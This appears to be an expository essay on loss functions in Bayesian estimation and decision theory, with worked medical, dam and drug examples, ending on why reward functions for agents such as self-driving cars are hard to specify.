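Applying costs afterwards works only if somebody eventually supplies them. An astronomer who measures the speed of a distant galaxy may never find anyone who can, but readers will still want a single figure. The full result of a Bayesian analysis is the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value given the data. Reducing it to one number requires a loss function, so many Bayesian statisticians want a default for when they don't know of a particular use.

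The usual default is squared error, which makes the mean the best estimate. Its weakness is that the estimate depends on how the analyst expresses the quantity. Suppose the standard deviation of an instrument's errors, a measure of their typical size, is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so its mean is 2. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then equally likely to be 1 or 9, so its mean is 5. But a standard deviation of 2 implies a variance of 4. Two colleagues with the same data and probabilities can therefore publish contradictory estimates if one estimates the standard deviation and the other estimates the variance. Switching from metres to centimetres doesn't cause this problem, because it multiplies every value by the same number, but squaring does, and so does converting kilometres per litre into litres per kilometre.

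Two colleagues can reach inconsistent estimates when one estimates a standard deviation and the other estimates the variance. Bernardo (2010), in *Integrated Objective Bayesian Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, finds this hard to explain to someone who only wants an estimate. In the discussion printed with the paper, Manuel Mendoza replies that the colleagues used different loss functions, because one squared the errors in the standard deviation and the other squared the errors in the variance. If both had used the first loss, converted correctly to the variance scale, they would have agreed on a standard deviation of 2 and a variance of 4. Bernardo accepts this for losses that measure something real, such as money. But an analyst with no use in mind has no reason to square errors on one scale rather than the other.

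### Scoring a reported distribution

Bernardo's alternative treats reporting a distribution as a decision. The possible actions are the distributions a scientist could report, and the utility measures how much information the report gives about the truth. In 1979 he argued that the natural utility is the log score with its sign reversed. It is singled out by being both proper and local. A local score depends only on the probability given to what actually happened.

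The Brier score is not local when there are three or more outcomes, because it adds up the squared errors for all of them. Suppose two forecasters both give dry weather a probability of 0.6, and it stays dry. One gave rain 0.4 and snow 0, and the other gave rain and snow 0.2 each. Their Brier scores are 0.32 and 0.24, but both have a log score of 0.51.

A short argument shows why only the log score will do. Let f(p) be the loss when an outcome with forecast probability p happens, and assume f is smooth. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on could shift a little probability from the first outcome to the second. If honesty is best, a tiny shift away from the honest forecast must leave the expected loss unchanged, which requires

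q₁ f′(q₁) = q₂ f′(q₂).

With three or more outcomes, q₁ and q₂ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1, so the product q f′(q) must be the same for every q. This means f(q) = −a log q + b, where a is positive and b is a constant. With only two outcomes, q₂ is always 1 − q₁, so the condition is weaker and the Brier score also meets it.

Locality is harder to defend when some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Suppose two forecasters each give a probability of 0.2 to a river rising to 5 metres, which it then does. One put the other 0.8 on 4 metres and the other put it on 1 metre. Both get a log score of 1.61, though the first forecast would have been much more useful to a family living by the river. Locality suits questions such as which of three genes causes a disease, where no wrong answer is closer to the truth than another.

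Dennis Lindley, who had supervised Bernardo's doctorate, objected that inference could stop at a statement of one's probabilities, without a loss function. If somebody later used those probabilities to act, the action would determine the loss function and they would abandon the default.

### Comparing models instead of numbers

The log score leads to a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If p is the correct distribution and a scientist reports q, the expected log score is higher than it need be by

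KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. Statisticians call this the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For the rare event with a true probability of 1%, forecasting 5% adds 0.0247 to the expected log score. If 5% were the true probability and the forecast were 1%, the divergence would be 0.0413, so the order matters.

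Christian Robert used the word "intrinsic" in 1996 for loss functions that compare probability models in this way. A standard deviation of 2 and a variance of 4 describe the same width of bell curve, so a loss that compares the curves has to be the same whichever parameter is used. Bernardo's intrinsic loss is the smaller of the two divergences, KL(p, q) and KL(q, p). Taking the smaller one makes the loss symmetric and keeps it finite when only one of the models rules out observations that the other allows.

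Suppose the instrument's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. For two such curves, with a smaller variance s and a larger variance t, the intrinsic loss per observation is

½ [s/t − 1 + ln(t/s)].

If the true variance is equally likely to be 1 or 9, an estimate v between them has an expected loss of

¼ [1/v − 1 + ln v] + ¼ [v/9 − 1 + ln(9/v)] = ¼ [1/v + v/9 − 2 + ln 9].

The terms in ln v cancel, and the rest is smallest when v² = 9, so the estimated variance v is 3 and the estimated standard deviation is √3, about 1.73. An analyst who started from standard deviations of 1 and 3 would get the same answer, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two variances.

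Other losses also pass this test and give different estimates. In the discussion, Gómez-Villegas asked why Bernardo didn't use just one of the two divergences, and the choice matters a good deal in this example.

| Loss | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, applied to each quantity separately | 2 | 5 |
| KL(true model, reported model) | 2.24 | 5 |
| KL(reported model, true model) | 1.34 | 1.8 |
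| Bernardo's intrinsic loss | 1.73 | 3 |

Only squared error gives figures that contradict each other. The log score leads most directly to KL(true model, reported model), since that is the extra score a scientist expects from reporting the wrong curve. This gives a variance of 5. Getting 3 instead takes a further preference for symmetry, and Mendoza found it hard to understand why symmetry should be required. Bernardo replied that it is not compulsory, but is welcome when one only wants to know the true value. Nozer Singpurwalla pointed out that an engineer who underestimates a variance may build something dangerous, while one who overestimates it leaves a wide margin of safety. A symmetric loss is wrong for this engineer because it treats the two errors as equally serious.

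### When similar models have very different costs

The most serious objection to intrinsic losses is that they measure how hard it is to tell two models apart, which may have little to do with how much harm comes from confusing them. Suppose a drug saves 500 lives per million patients but causes a fatal reaction in either 1 patient in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. A regulator should approve the drug at the lower risk, where it kills 100 patients per million, but not at the higher risk, where it kills 1,000 per million, 500 more than it saves.

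The intrinsic loss from confusing these two risks is only 0.00067 per patient, less than the 0.00080 from confusing a 50% chance of a mild headache with a 52% chance. Fatal reactions are so rare at either risk that most patients' results would look the same under both models.

A small divergence does protect users whose losses are limited. Suppose the divergence between two models is D, and a user's loss is M greater in the worst outcome than in the best. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected loss of any decision then differs between the models by at most M√(D/2), or about 0.018 × M when D = 0.00067. This is reassuring if the worst outcome is a headache. If it is a death, the bound allows a difference of 18,300 deaths per million patients, which is too large to help the regulator.

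The intrinsic loss can also be large when an error has little practical effect. In an experiment on psychic powers, a subject tried to influence a machine designed to produce zeros and ones with equal probability, and succeeded in 52,263,471 of 104,490,000 trials (50.018%). The intrinsic loss grows in proportion to the number of observations, so even a small excess produces a large loss over this many trials. Bernardo calculates an expected loss of about 7 for treating the probability as exactly one half, which corresponds to evidence of more than 1,000 to 1 against that value. He concludes that the machine probably had a small bias. A casino that took the machine to be fair would misjudge its takings by about 35 cents for every thousand $1 bets at even odds. By contrast, the intrinsic loss from confusing the two risks of death in a 1,000-patient trial of the drug is only 0.67.

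Sprenger (2012), in *The Renegade Subjectivist*, asks what use it is to reject the value of one half when the effect is too small to be scientifically interesting. He had also argued, in the discussion of Bernardo's paper, that intrinsic losses should be justified on practical grounds. In his view, people use them because they don't know the true loss and because the mathematics is convenient. He thought the intrinsic loss was unsuitable for many problems, including theoretical ones, because it has no upper limit. Bernardo defended the lack of a limit as a way to represent the possibility of being totally wrong, but he largely agreed with Sprenger about the status of the default. He describes intrinsic losses as conventional choices that scientists can agree on and compare with their other analyses.

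Bernardo's example is a pharmacologist who has to recommend a dose. Too much may be toxic, while too little can be topped up, so the pharmacologist should recommend far less than the intrinsic estimate. Bernardo thinks the pharmacologist will still want to know the intrinsic estimate, to see how much the costs of error changed the recommendation. This is a reasonable role for a default, as long as the scientist also publishes the posterior distribution, because the regulator needs the probability that the higher risk is the true one, which no single estimate provides.

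### Treating every mistake as equally bad

A default estimate may not require a default loss. Brand (2024), in *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation*, starts from situations where only one answer is right and all mistakes are equally bad, such as science that aims to settle on a single theory, or a decision so important that any error would be ruinous.

When the possibilities are discrete, the best choice in such a situation is the most probable one. If an instrument's standard deviation is 1 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, the best estimate is 1. Bernardo's compromise between the two values would certainly be wrong.

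A continuous quantity needs more care, because every exact value has probability zero. Brand deals with this by counting an estimate as right if its loss is below a small tolerance, ε, and then shrinking ε towards zero. For a single parameter θ, a smooth loss near the true value is about ½Hd², where d is the error and H measures how steeply the loss curves upwards. An estimate then counts as right if d is below √(2ε/H). The probability of this is roughly the posterior density at the estimate, f(θ), multiplied by the width of that interval, so the best estimate is the one with the largest value of

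f(θ) / √H.

This still depends on the loss through H. Brand therefore adds axioms about what makes a loss reasonable. One requires the loss to stay the same when the analyst expresses the parameter differently, and another requires the same for the observations. With the full set of axioms, H can be replaced by the Fisher information, a measure of how quickly the model changes as θ changes. Many loss functions satisfy the axioms, but they all produce the same estimate, which Wallace and Freeman had proposed in 1987 for other reasons.

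For a bell curve with a known centre, the Fisher information about the standard deviation σ is 2/σ² per observation, so the rule is to maximise σ f(σ). For the variance v, it is 1/(2v²), so the rule is to maximise v f(v). Converting a density from one scale to the other gives σ f(σ) = 2v f(v), so both rules pick the same curve. Taking the peak of each density would usually pick different curves.

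The axioms apply only after we assume that all mistakes are equally bad, though they can seem to assume almost nothing about how bad errors are. An error-intolerant doctor would send home a patient with a 20% probability of pneumonia, however bad a missed case might be. Brand suggests that a hospital algorithm could settle on one diagnosis and base the whole treatment on it, which would be consistent and easier to question than a dose averaged over several diagnoses. But medical errors are rarely equally bad, and high stakes usually make the differences between them more important.

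### Updating beliefs with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, use a loss at an earlier stage, when an analyst learns from the data. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each parameter value by its likelihood, which is the probability of the data if that value is correct. This requires a model of the entire process that produced the data, even if the analyst only wants to know a median. They replace the likelihood with a loss:

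posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp[−w × loss(θ, data)].

The number w sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. If the loss is the log score of a full model and w is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

They derive the formula by choosing the posterior that minimises the expected loss on the data plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. They also require coherence, meaning two observations must lead to the same posterior whether they arrive together or one after the other. Within their framework, only the Kullback-Leibler divergence meets this requirement, and using it as the penalty gives the exponential formula.

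In one application, Bissiri and colleagues looked for genetic variants associated with survival in 918 patients with colon cancer. A full model would also have to describe how a typical patient's risk of death changes over time. They weren't studying that, so they used a loss based only on the order in which patients died. This loss is a log score for part of the data, so they could leave w at 1.

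With most other losses, somebody has to choose w. Suppose a clinic's median waiting time is either 10 or 12 minutes, with equal prior probability, and five patients wait 9, 11, 12, 13 and 15 minutes. The loss is the total distance between the proposed median and the observations. It is 12 for a median of 10 and 8 for a median of 12, so the odds in favour of 12 are exp(4w). A median of 12 then has probability 98% if w = 1, but 60% if w = 0.1. If the clinic recorded the waits in seconds, the difference in loss would be 240 instead of 4, and the analyst would have to divide w by 60 to reach the same conclusion.

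Bissiri and colleagues describe five ways to set w and don't recommend one over the others. An analyst can choose w by judgment, treat it as another unknown, or decide how many observations the prior is worth. The analyst can also adjust w until the posterior intervals match conventional confidence intervals, or make the expected loss from one observation equal to the expected loss from the prior. For squared error and a bell-shaped prior, the last method gives w = 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the observations. Ordinary updating with a bell-curve model would use the same value. But this method requires some knowledge of how the data vary, and the framework was meant to reduce the need for that. It also fails for a completely flat prior, because it would set w to zero and ignore the data.

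The loss in this formula defines the quantity the analyst is learning about, which for the clinic is the median. The analyst therefore has to know which quantity matters, but not how anyone will use it. A manager deciding how many chairs to put in the waiting room needs a second loss function that weighs an empty chair against a patient left standing.

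## How should one decide when several loss functions remain possible?

A default estimate is little help to doctors who must decide today whether to treat a patient. Suppose they assign a loss of 1 to a needless course of antibiotics and think the loss from a missed pneumonia is equally likely to be 99 or 1. If the patient has a 10% probability of pneumonia, treating has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in either case. Withholding treatment has an expected loss of 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 if the loss from a miss is 99, but only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if it is 1.

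The doctors could use any of four rules:

- Average the losses. Withholding has an average expected loss of (9.9 + 0.1)/2 = 5.0, against 0.9 for treating, so they treat.
- Minimise the worst expected loss. The worst figure is 9.9 for withholding and 0.9 for treating, so they treat.
- Minimise the worst regret, which here means the extra expected loss compared with the best action under the same loss function. Treating has a regret of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if a miss costs 1, and withholding has a regret of 9.9 − 0.9 = 9.0 if a miss costs 99, so they treat.
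- Discard an action only if another is at least as good under every loss function and better under at least one. Each action is better under one of the two, so the doctors discard neither and still have to choose.

### How the rules differ

Only averaging uses the probabilities of the loss functions. If the doctors gave a 5% probability to a miss costing 99, the average miss would cost 5.9, and withholding treatment would have an expected loss of 0.59. They would withhold treatment if they averaged, but still treat if they minimised the worst expected loss or the worst regret. Ignoring the probabilities helps people who can list the possible costs but can't say how likely each one is. It also gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the list. If one doctor adds the possibility that a miss costs 9,999, minimising the worst expected loss means treating everyone whose probability of pneumonia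 exceeds 1 in 10,000.

Wald's original rule is even more pessimistic because it is based on the worst outcome as well as the worst loss function. Withholding treatment could lead to a loss of 99, while treating leads to a loss of at most 1, so the hospital would treat even a patient with a one-in-a-million chance of pneumonia. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, object that this amounts to playing against a malevolent nature that sees each action and then picks the worst outcome, regardless of the evidence.

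A different fault of minimising the worst regret is that adding an option that would not be chosen can change the choice between two others. Suppose drug X has expected losses of 2 and 5 under two loss functions, and drug Y has 6 and 0. The worst regret is 5 for X and 4 for Y, so a doctor using this rule picks Y. If drug Z then becomes available, with expected losses of 0 and 20, the worst regret rises to 6 for Y and stays at 5 for X. The doctor switches to X, even though Z has a worst regret of 20 and would not be chosen itself.

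Actions that aren't best under any loss function on the list should still be considered. Suppose the hospital can also keep the patient overnight for observation, with an expected loss of 1.4 if a miss costs 99 and 0.3 if it costs 1. At either cost, another action has a lower expected loss. But observation has an average expected loss of 0.85 and a worst regret of 0.5, both lower than for treating, so the doctors should observe the patient if they want to minimise either quantity. If they want to minimise the worst expected loss, they should still treat.

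Economists study the discarding rule as a theory of incomplete preferences, in which someone may be unable to rank two options and yet not consider them equally good. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) recounts Robert Aumann's 1962 argument that it is too strong to assume people can rank everything. Later work describes such a person by a set of utility functions, and the person prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. This suits an analyst who prepares a shortlist for somebody else, but a doctor with a patient waiting has to choose one option.

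### The choice of scale

The doctors fixed the cost of a needless treatment at 1. They could instead scale each pair of costs to add up to 1. The costs would then be 0.01 for a needless treatment and 0.99 for a miss under the harsh loss function, and 0.5 for each under the lenient one. Rescaling changes what the doctors do when they are unsure which loss function is right. The table gives the expected losses for the patient with a 10% probability of pneumonia.

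| Action and scale | Harsh loss | Lenient loss | Average | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat, needless treatment costs 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Withhold, needless treatment costs 1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Treat, costs add up to 1 | 0.009 | 0.45 | 0.2295 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Withhold, costs add up to 1 | 0.099 | 0.05 | 0.0745 | 0.099 | 0.09 |

The doctors treat under all three rules that pick an action when they use the first scale, and withhold treatment under all three when they use the second. The averaged threshold rises from about 2% to 25.5%, as it did for the two hospitals that might buy the X-ray model. The change of scale divides the harsh losses by 100 and the lenient ones by 2, so the weight of the lenient loss function relative to the harsh one becomes 50 times as large.

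The right scale depends on what the doctors are unsure about. If they know how much harm antibiotics do and are unsure only how bad a missed pneumonia is, they should hold the loss from a needless treatment fixed, which gives the threshold of 2%. If they know how bad a miss is and are unsure whether antibiotics do a lot of harm, perhaps through resistance, they should fix the loss from a miss at 99 and let the loss from a needless treatment be 1 or 99. The average loss from a needless treatment is then 50, and the threshold is 50/149, or about 34%. The thresholds differ even though the two possible ratios between the losses are the same in both cases. Making the losses add up to 1 is convenient for scoring forecasts, but the doctors would need some medical reason to do it here.

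Discarding doesn't depend on the scale. The doctors treat above 50%, withhold treatment below 1%, and need another way to decide about patients in between.

### Averaging when costs and outcomes are related

Averaging has a convenient property when the cost of an error is independent of the outcome. If L is the uncertain loss function, Y the outcome and a an action, then

E[L(a, Y)] = Σ p(y) E[L(a, y)],

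where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. The decision maker can therefore replace all the possible loss functions with a single mean loss and choose the Bayes action as usual. That is why the doctors could treat a miss as costing 50.

But costs and outcomes are often related. Suppose half of the patients with a certain X-ray are frail, and the cost of missing pneumonia is 99 for them and 1 for the others. The hospital's records don't show who is frail. Of the frail patients, 2.8% have pneumonia, against 0.2% of the others, so the overall rate is 1.5%. The expected loss from withholding treatment is 0.5 × 0.028 × 99 + 0.5 × 0.002 × 1, or about 1.39. The expected loss from treating is 0.985, so the hospital should treat. If it used the mean cost of 50, it would calculate the loss from withholding as 0.015 × 50 = 0.75 and wrongly decide not to treat.

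The mistake was to average the cost over all patients when only ill patients can be missed. About 93% of the ill patients are frail, so the average cost of a miss is about 92. The hospital can still use one mean loss, but it has to calculate the mean separately for each outcome, which requires knowing how illness and frailty are related. Changing the data used to calculate the probabilities can also change the mean cost. An accountant who lists average costs without looking at the medical records could therefore give the hospital the wrong costs, even if every average is correct.

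### Averaging over people who disagree

People who disagree may differ in their probabilities as well as their costs, and averaging each separately can lead to a choice that none of them wants. Suppose two surgeons deciding whether to operate both count a missed disease as a loss of 1. The first is 90% sure of the disease and thinks a needless operation is four times as bad as a miss, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for operating and 0.9 for not operating. The second puts the probability at 2% and thinks a needless operation is 1/99 as bad as a miss, so the expected loss is about 0.01 for operating and 0.02 for not operating. Both would operate. But their average probability is 46% and their average cost of a needless operation is about 2.0, which gives an expected loss of about 1.08 for operating and 0.46 for not operating, so the averages favor not operating.

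Schervish and Kadane (1991) looked for compromises that respect every preference two Bayesians share and also maximise expected utility, and found that these exist only under very restrictive conditions. A committee can still reach a decision by voting or by deferring to one member, but it should be wary of describing the result as the Bayes action of an average member, particularly when the members agree on what to do for incompatible reasons.

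### Can choices separate beliefs from costs?

An observer generally can't tell from people's choices how much they disagree about probabilities and how much about costs. Suppose a doctor puts the probability of pneumonia at 10% and considers a miss 99 times as bad as a needless treatment. The odds of pneumonia are 1 to 9, and 99 × 1/9 = 11, so the doctor considers withholding treatment 11 times as bad as treating. A colleague who considers the two errors equally bad but puts the probability at 11/12, about 92%, gets the same ratio. If the colleague's other losses for ill patients are also 1/99 of the doctor's, the two will agree about every possible treatment for this patient.

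*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that, when there are two outcomes, an observer can guess any probability between 0 and 1 and rescale the utilities in each outcome so that the guess fits all the person's choices. Herman Rubin showed in 1987 that probabilities and losses cannot be separated even under a weak set of axioms for rational behaviour. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, explain that this is because Bayesian decision theory uses the prior, the likelihood and the loss only through their product.

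A person's bets don't reveal her probabilities unless we also know how much she values money in each outcome. Suppose a homeowner will pay at most $2 for a contract that pays $100 if her house burns down. She may think the probability of a fire is 2%, or she may think it is 1% and that a dollar would be worth twice as much to her after a fire. The standard method of inferring probabilities from bets assumes that money, or some other prize, has the same value in every outcome. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls this assumption arbitrary and untestable, and cites Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane among others who found that choices alone cannot reveal a person's true probabilities.

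How much this matters depends on the purpose. An insurer who only wants to predict what the homeowner will buy can use either explanation, since both fit her choices. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) accepts the usual assumption for such predictions, but accepts it for finding out what somebody believes only if that person has no stake in the outcome. The error can be large. In an example from *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), an agent who believes an event has a probability of 10% seems to give it a probability of 90%, because the agent's utilities are on a scale 81 times as large when the event happens.

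One remedy is to ask about hypothetical choices as well. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) showed that probabilities and utilities can both be recovered if a person's actual preferences are consistent with the preferences they would have under a stated probability. For example, a researcher can ask a doctor whether she would treat a patient if 1% of similar patients had pneumonia. Because the question supplies the probability, her answer gives information about the costs of errors. The researcher can then use those costs to interpret what she does for a real patient. The method assumes that the doctor would act as she says she would.

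Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities and leave the costs to users holds up best when someone can check the probabilities against outcomes. A hospital that finds its forecasts calibrated has evidence for them that doesn't depend on anyone's choices. An expert's probability for a unique event, such as the failure of a new kind of dam, has no such record. If the expert gives 5% because that figure leads to a decision she is comfortable with, the figure already includes her caution, and an engineer who then applies a low threshold will count it twice. The engineer can ask the expert how she reached the figure, but can't find the mistake by looking at her decisions.

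### When more data makes the loss matter less

In robust Bayesian analysis, statisticians replace a single prior or loss function with a class of them and calculate how much the answer varies. They have mostly varied the prior. In *Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory* (2004), Abraham and Cadre vary the loss instead and point out that this also covers many problems about priors. For example, suppose a standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so the best estimate under squared error is 2. If errors count three times as much when the true value is 3, the best estimate becomes (1 × 1 + 3 × 3)/4 = 2.5. An analyst who used ordinary squared error but gave 3 a 75% probability would get the same estimate.

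In one of their examples, squared error is roughly right, but errors in one direction may be up to four times as bad as errors in the other, and it is not known which direction is worse. If the posterior distribution is bell-shaped, the best estimate under any of these losses lies within about 0.55 posterior standard deviations of the mean. With 100 times as many observations, the posterior standard deviation shrinks to about a tenth, and so does the range of best estimates. The largest regret from using the mean shrinks to a hundredth, because expected loss rises with the square of the distance from the best estimate. Abraham and Cadre prove that the range and the regret shrink at these rates for much broader classes of losses.

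The result depends on the same action being best under every loss once the unknown quantity is known. This is true of the losses in this example, since the best estimate of a known quantity is the quantity itself.

In their second example, the losses lead to different decisions even then. An engineer must choose the height of a dam. Construction costs 10 per metre, and a flood costs 100 for each metre by which the water rises above the dam. By the threshold rule, the engineer should add height as long as the probability that the water will rise above the dam exceeds 10/100. Peak water levels follow an exponential distribution, and if their mean is 2 metres, the best height is 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6 metres.

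Abraham and Cadre then allow the true loss to depart from this formula. They multiply the loss by a factor that, at one extreme, rises from 0.5 for low dams towards 1.5 for high ones and, at the other, falls as the dam gets higher. With 100 simulated water levels, the best height was 4.5 metres under the standard formula, but it ranged from 2.7 to 7.7 metres under the other losses they allow. Building to 4.5 metres could lead to a regret of up to 19.5, compared with an expected loss of only about 65 at that height.

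More data on water levels would hardly narrow the range of best heights, which would still be about 5 metres even if the engineer knew the distribution of water levels exactly. To narrow it, the engineer has to learn more about construction costs and flood damage.

With more patient records, a hospital may become certain that 10% of patients with a particular X-ray finding have pneumonia, but a doctor who treats when the probability is above 1% will still disagree with one who treats only above 50%. A further test on one of these patients could end the disagreement about that patient by moving their probability of pneumonia below 1% or above 50%.

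### Changing the model and keeping the loss

Watson and Holmes keep the loss fixed and ask what happens if the probability model is slightly wrong. They consider all distributions within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of C from the analyst's and calculate each action's worst expected loss over them. The analyst can then see whether a small error in the model would change the decision.

Suppose a miss costs 99, a needless treatment costs 1 and a patient's probability of pneumonia is 0.5%. Withholding treatment has an expected loss of 0.495 and treating has one of 0.995, so the doctor should withhold treatment. With C = 0.01, the neighbourhood includes probabilities from zero to about 1.8%. The worst expected loss is then about 1.77 for withholding and 1 for treating, so a doctor who wants protection against errors of this size in the probability should treat. If the doctor decides using a single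 probability, raising it from 0.5% to 1.8% has the same effect on the choice as keeping it at 0.5% and raising the cost of a miss from 99 to about 360.

Because of this equivalence, Robert and Rousseau want analysts to test the robustness of the loss as well as the model. They object that Watson and Holmes use a different distribution for each action. In the example, the doctor evaluates withholding as if the probability were 1.8% and treating as if it were zero, and no single belief about the patient fits both. They also argue that the method can give false reassurance when there is a lot of data. The posterior then concentrates around one value, and so does every distribution within a fixed divergence of it, so the decision will look robust even if the model is badly wrong.

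In *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models*, Martin, Prim and Williams (2026) also hold the loss fixed, but they derive the set of probabilities from the data instead of choosing a radius C. They rank actions by their highest expected loss over that set. They prove that the method rarely favours an action that would look poor to somebody with partial knowledge of the true value, and that its extra caution disappears in large samples. The method would not help the dam engineer, because more data would not remove the uncertainty about the costs.

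### Finding out what the costs are

In principle, a decision maker can work out their loss function by comparing gambles. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that a loss function follows from any preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rationality. For example, a doctor can ask what chance of a missed pneumonia would be as bad as the certainty of a needless course of antibiotics. If the answer is 1 in 99, a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a needless course. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that it can be hard in practice to know what the loss should be, and they mention intrinsic losses and random losses as ways to deal with this.

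People are bad at judging small chances, so the researcher shouldn't rely on one answer. The researcher can ask again in a different form, for instance by describing 1,000 patients and asking how many needless treatments would be acceptable to catch one more case. The researcher can also compare the answers with the doctor's actual decisions. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors' survey answers implied a threshold for blood-clot drugs about four times as high as the one implied by the same hospitals' prescribing records. A gap like that doesn't show which threshold is right, because prescriptions reflect doctors' beliefs about the risk as well as how bad they consider each kind of error. But it is a reason for the hospital to talk to its doctors before building either threshold into software.

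One can also check a loss function by plotting each action's possible losses under the model, as Watson and Holmes suggest. For the patient with a 10% probability of pneumonia, withholding treatment has a 90% chance of no loss and a 10% chance of a loss of 99. Treating has a 90% chance of a loss of 1. If the doctor sees this and still prefers to withhold treatment, a loss of 99 probably doesn't represent her view of leaving pneumonia untreated.

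Cressie wants decision makers to state a common unit for comparing the options, and complains that statisticians have worked far less on loss functions than on probability distributions. But a rough estimate of how the losses compare is often enough. If a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, the doctor only has to know whether missing it is more than nine times as bad as treating the patient needlessly.

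### Paying for information and waiting for it

Cressie defines the value of information as the expected improvement in a decision or forecast from having extra data. At a 10% probability of pneumonia, with the loss from needless treatment fixed at 1, the doctors who average the two possible losses from a miss would treat, with an expected loss of 0.9. If they could first learn which loss was correct, they would treat if it was the larger one, with an expected loss of 0.9, and withhold treatment if it was the smaller one, with an expected loss of 0.1. The average would be 0.5, so learning the loss from a miss is worth 0.4 per patient. A perfect test for pneumonia would be worth 0.9 per patient, but the hospital would have to repeat it for each one, while it could learn the loss from a miss once and use it for all of them. At a 60% probability, learning that loss is worth nothing, because the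 doctors would treat under both loss functions.

Information is most valuable before a decision that can't be undone. Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 40 and destroy a wetland that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 60. The wetland's expected value is 35, so building now has an expected gain of 5. If the government spends a year finding out what the wetland is worth, it gives up benefits of 4. It would then build only if the wetland turned out to be worth 10, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.5 × (36 − 10) = 13. Waiting is better than building now, and would be even if the delay reduced the benefits by 19.

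The extra gain comes from the chance to change the plan. If the government could restore the wetland cheaply, it could build now and correct any mistake later. If it learned nothing from the year's study, it would face the same choice with a smaller expected gain of 1, so building at once would have been better. Ecologists can find out which species depend on the wetland, but they can't settle how much those species matter compared with electricity. A delay can still help with that dispute if residents use the time to negotiate or vote. It can also reveal a harm that nobody had listed, which none of the four rules takes into account.

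An engineer can sometimes act now and still keep options open. For example, a low dam built on foundations strong enough for a high one protects the valley while people learn more about flood damage. The stronger foundations cost extra, and that money is wasted if nobody raises the dam.

Waiting can do irreversible harm too. A flood may come while the government is studying the wetland, and a patient with untreated pneumonia may die during a night of observation. Cressie argues that making no decision is also a decision with consequences, and calls uncertainty a poor excuse for failing to act. The doctors should therefore give observation an expected loss that includes deaths during the night, and compare it with the expected losses of the other actions.

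## Why is a reward function for an agent harder to specify?

A doctor who distrusts a forecast can order a test or keep the patient overnight. A self-driving car steers and brakes on its own calculations many times a second, following a policy trained on a reward function that somebody wrote long before. That reward function is harder to write than a forecaster's loss function for four reasons.

The car's reward function has to include the costs of errors, because nobody applies them after the car produces its output. The X-ray model gives a patient a 20% probability of pneumonia, and doctors with different thresholds can each make the right choice for themselves. But when a car pulls out into traffic, it has already traded the time saved against the risk of a crash, on behalf of its passengers and everyone else on the road. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and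 colleagues (2021) also count manufacturers, regulators and nearby residents among the people with a stake, and expect the right weights to differ between regions.

Rewards also add up over time, so a small reward that the agent can collect repeatedly may outweigh a large penalty that it rarely incurs. Very different behavior can also earn the same total. Suppose the reward for a trip is the share of the route completed. A car that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does a car that finishes half of its trips and cancels the others before setting out. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car for commuting. Many training methods also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, as in one paper that Knox and colleagues reviewed, a crash one minute away counts for only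 0.24% of its penalty.

An agent's actions lead it into situations that its designer never assigned a value to. A forecast for one patient rarely affects which patient comes next, but a car that takes a shortcut through a supermarket car park will meet trolleys and children, even if its designer only thought about roads. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with contracts, which leave gaps because covering every contingency is impossible or too expensive. People sometimes leave those gaps deliberately and expect a court to fill them later, but a car has no court to consult while it is driving.

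Finally, optimisation tends to select policies whose reward overstates their quality. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and their rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest reward will be too high by about 3.2 on average. With a million policies, the figure is about 4.9, so a more thorough search finds a larger error. An agent can also create new errors because its actions can change the things its reward depends on, whereas a weather forecaster can't change the weather to improve a Brier score.

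### The crash rate inside a penalty

Suppose a car earns +1 for every kilometre it drives and −1,000 for every crash, while a parked car earns nothing. If the car crashes once every D kilometres, its average reward per kilometre is

1 − 1,000/D,

which is positive when D is above 1,000. Driving therefore earns more than staying parked whenever the car crashes less than once per 1,000 km. A designer who picks the penalty has also picked the crash rate at which the car should stop driving, perhaps without noticing. The calculation works like the threshold c for treating a patient, with the risk of a crash in the next kilometre in place of the probability of disease.

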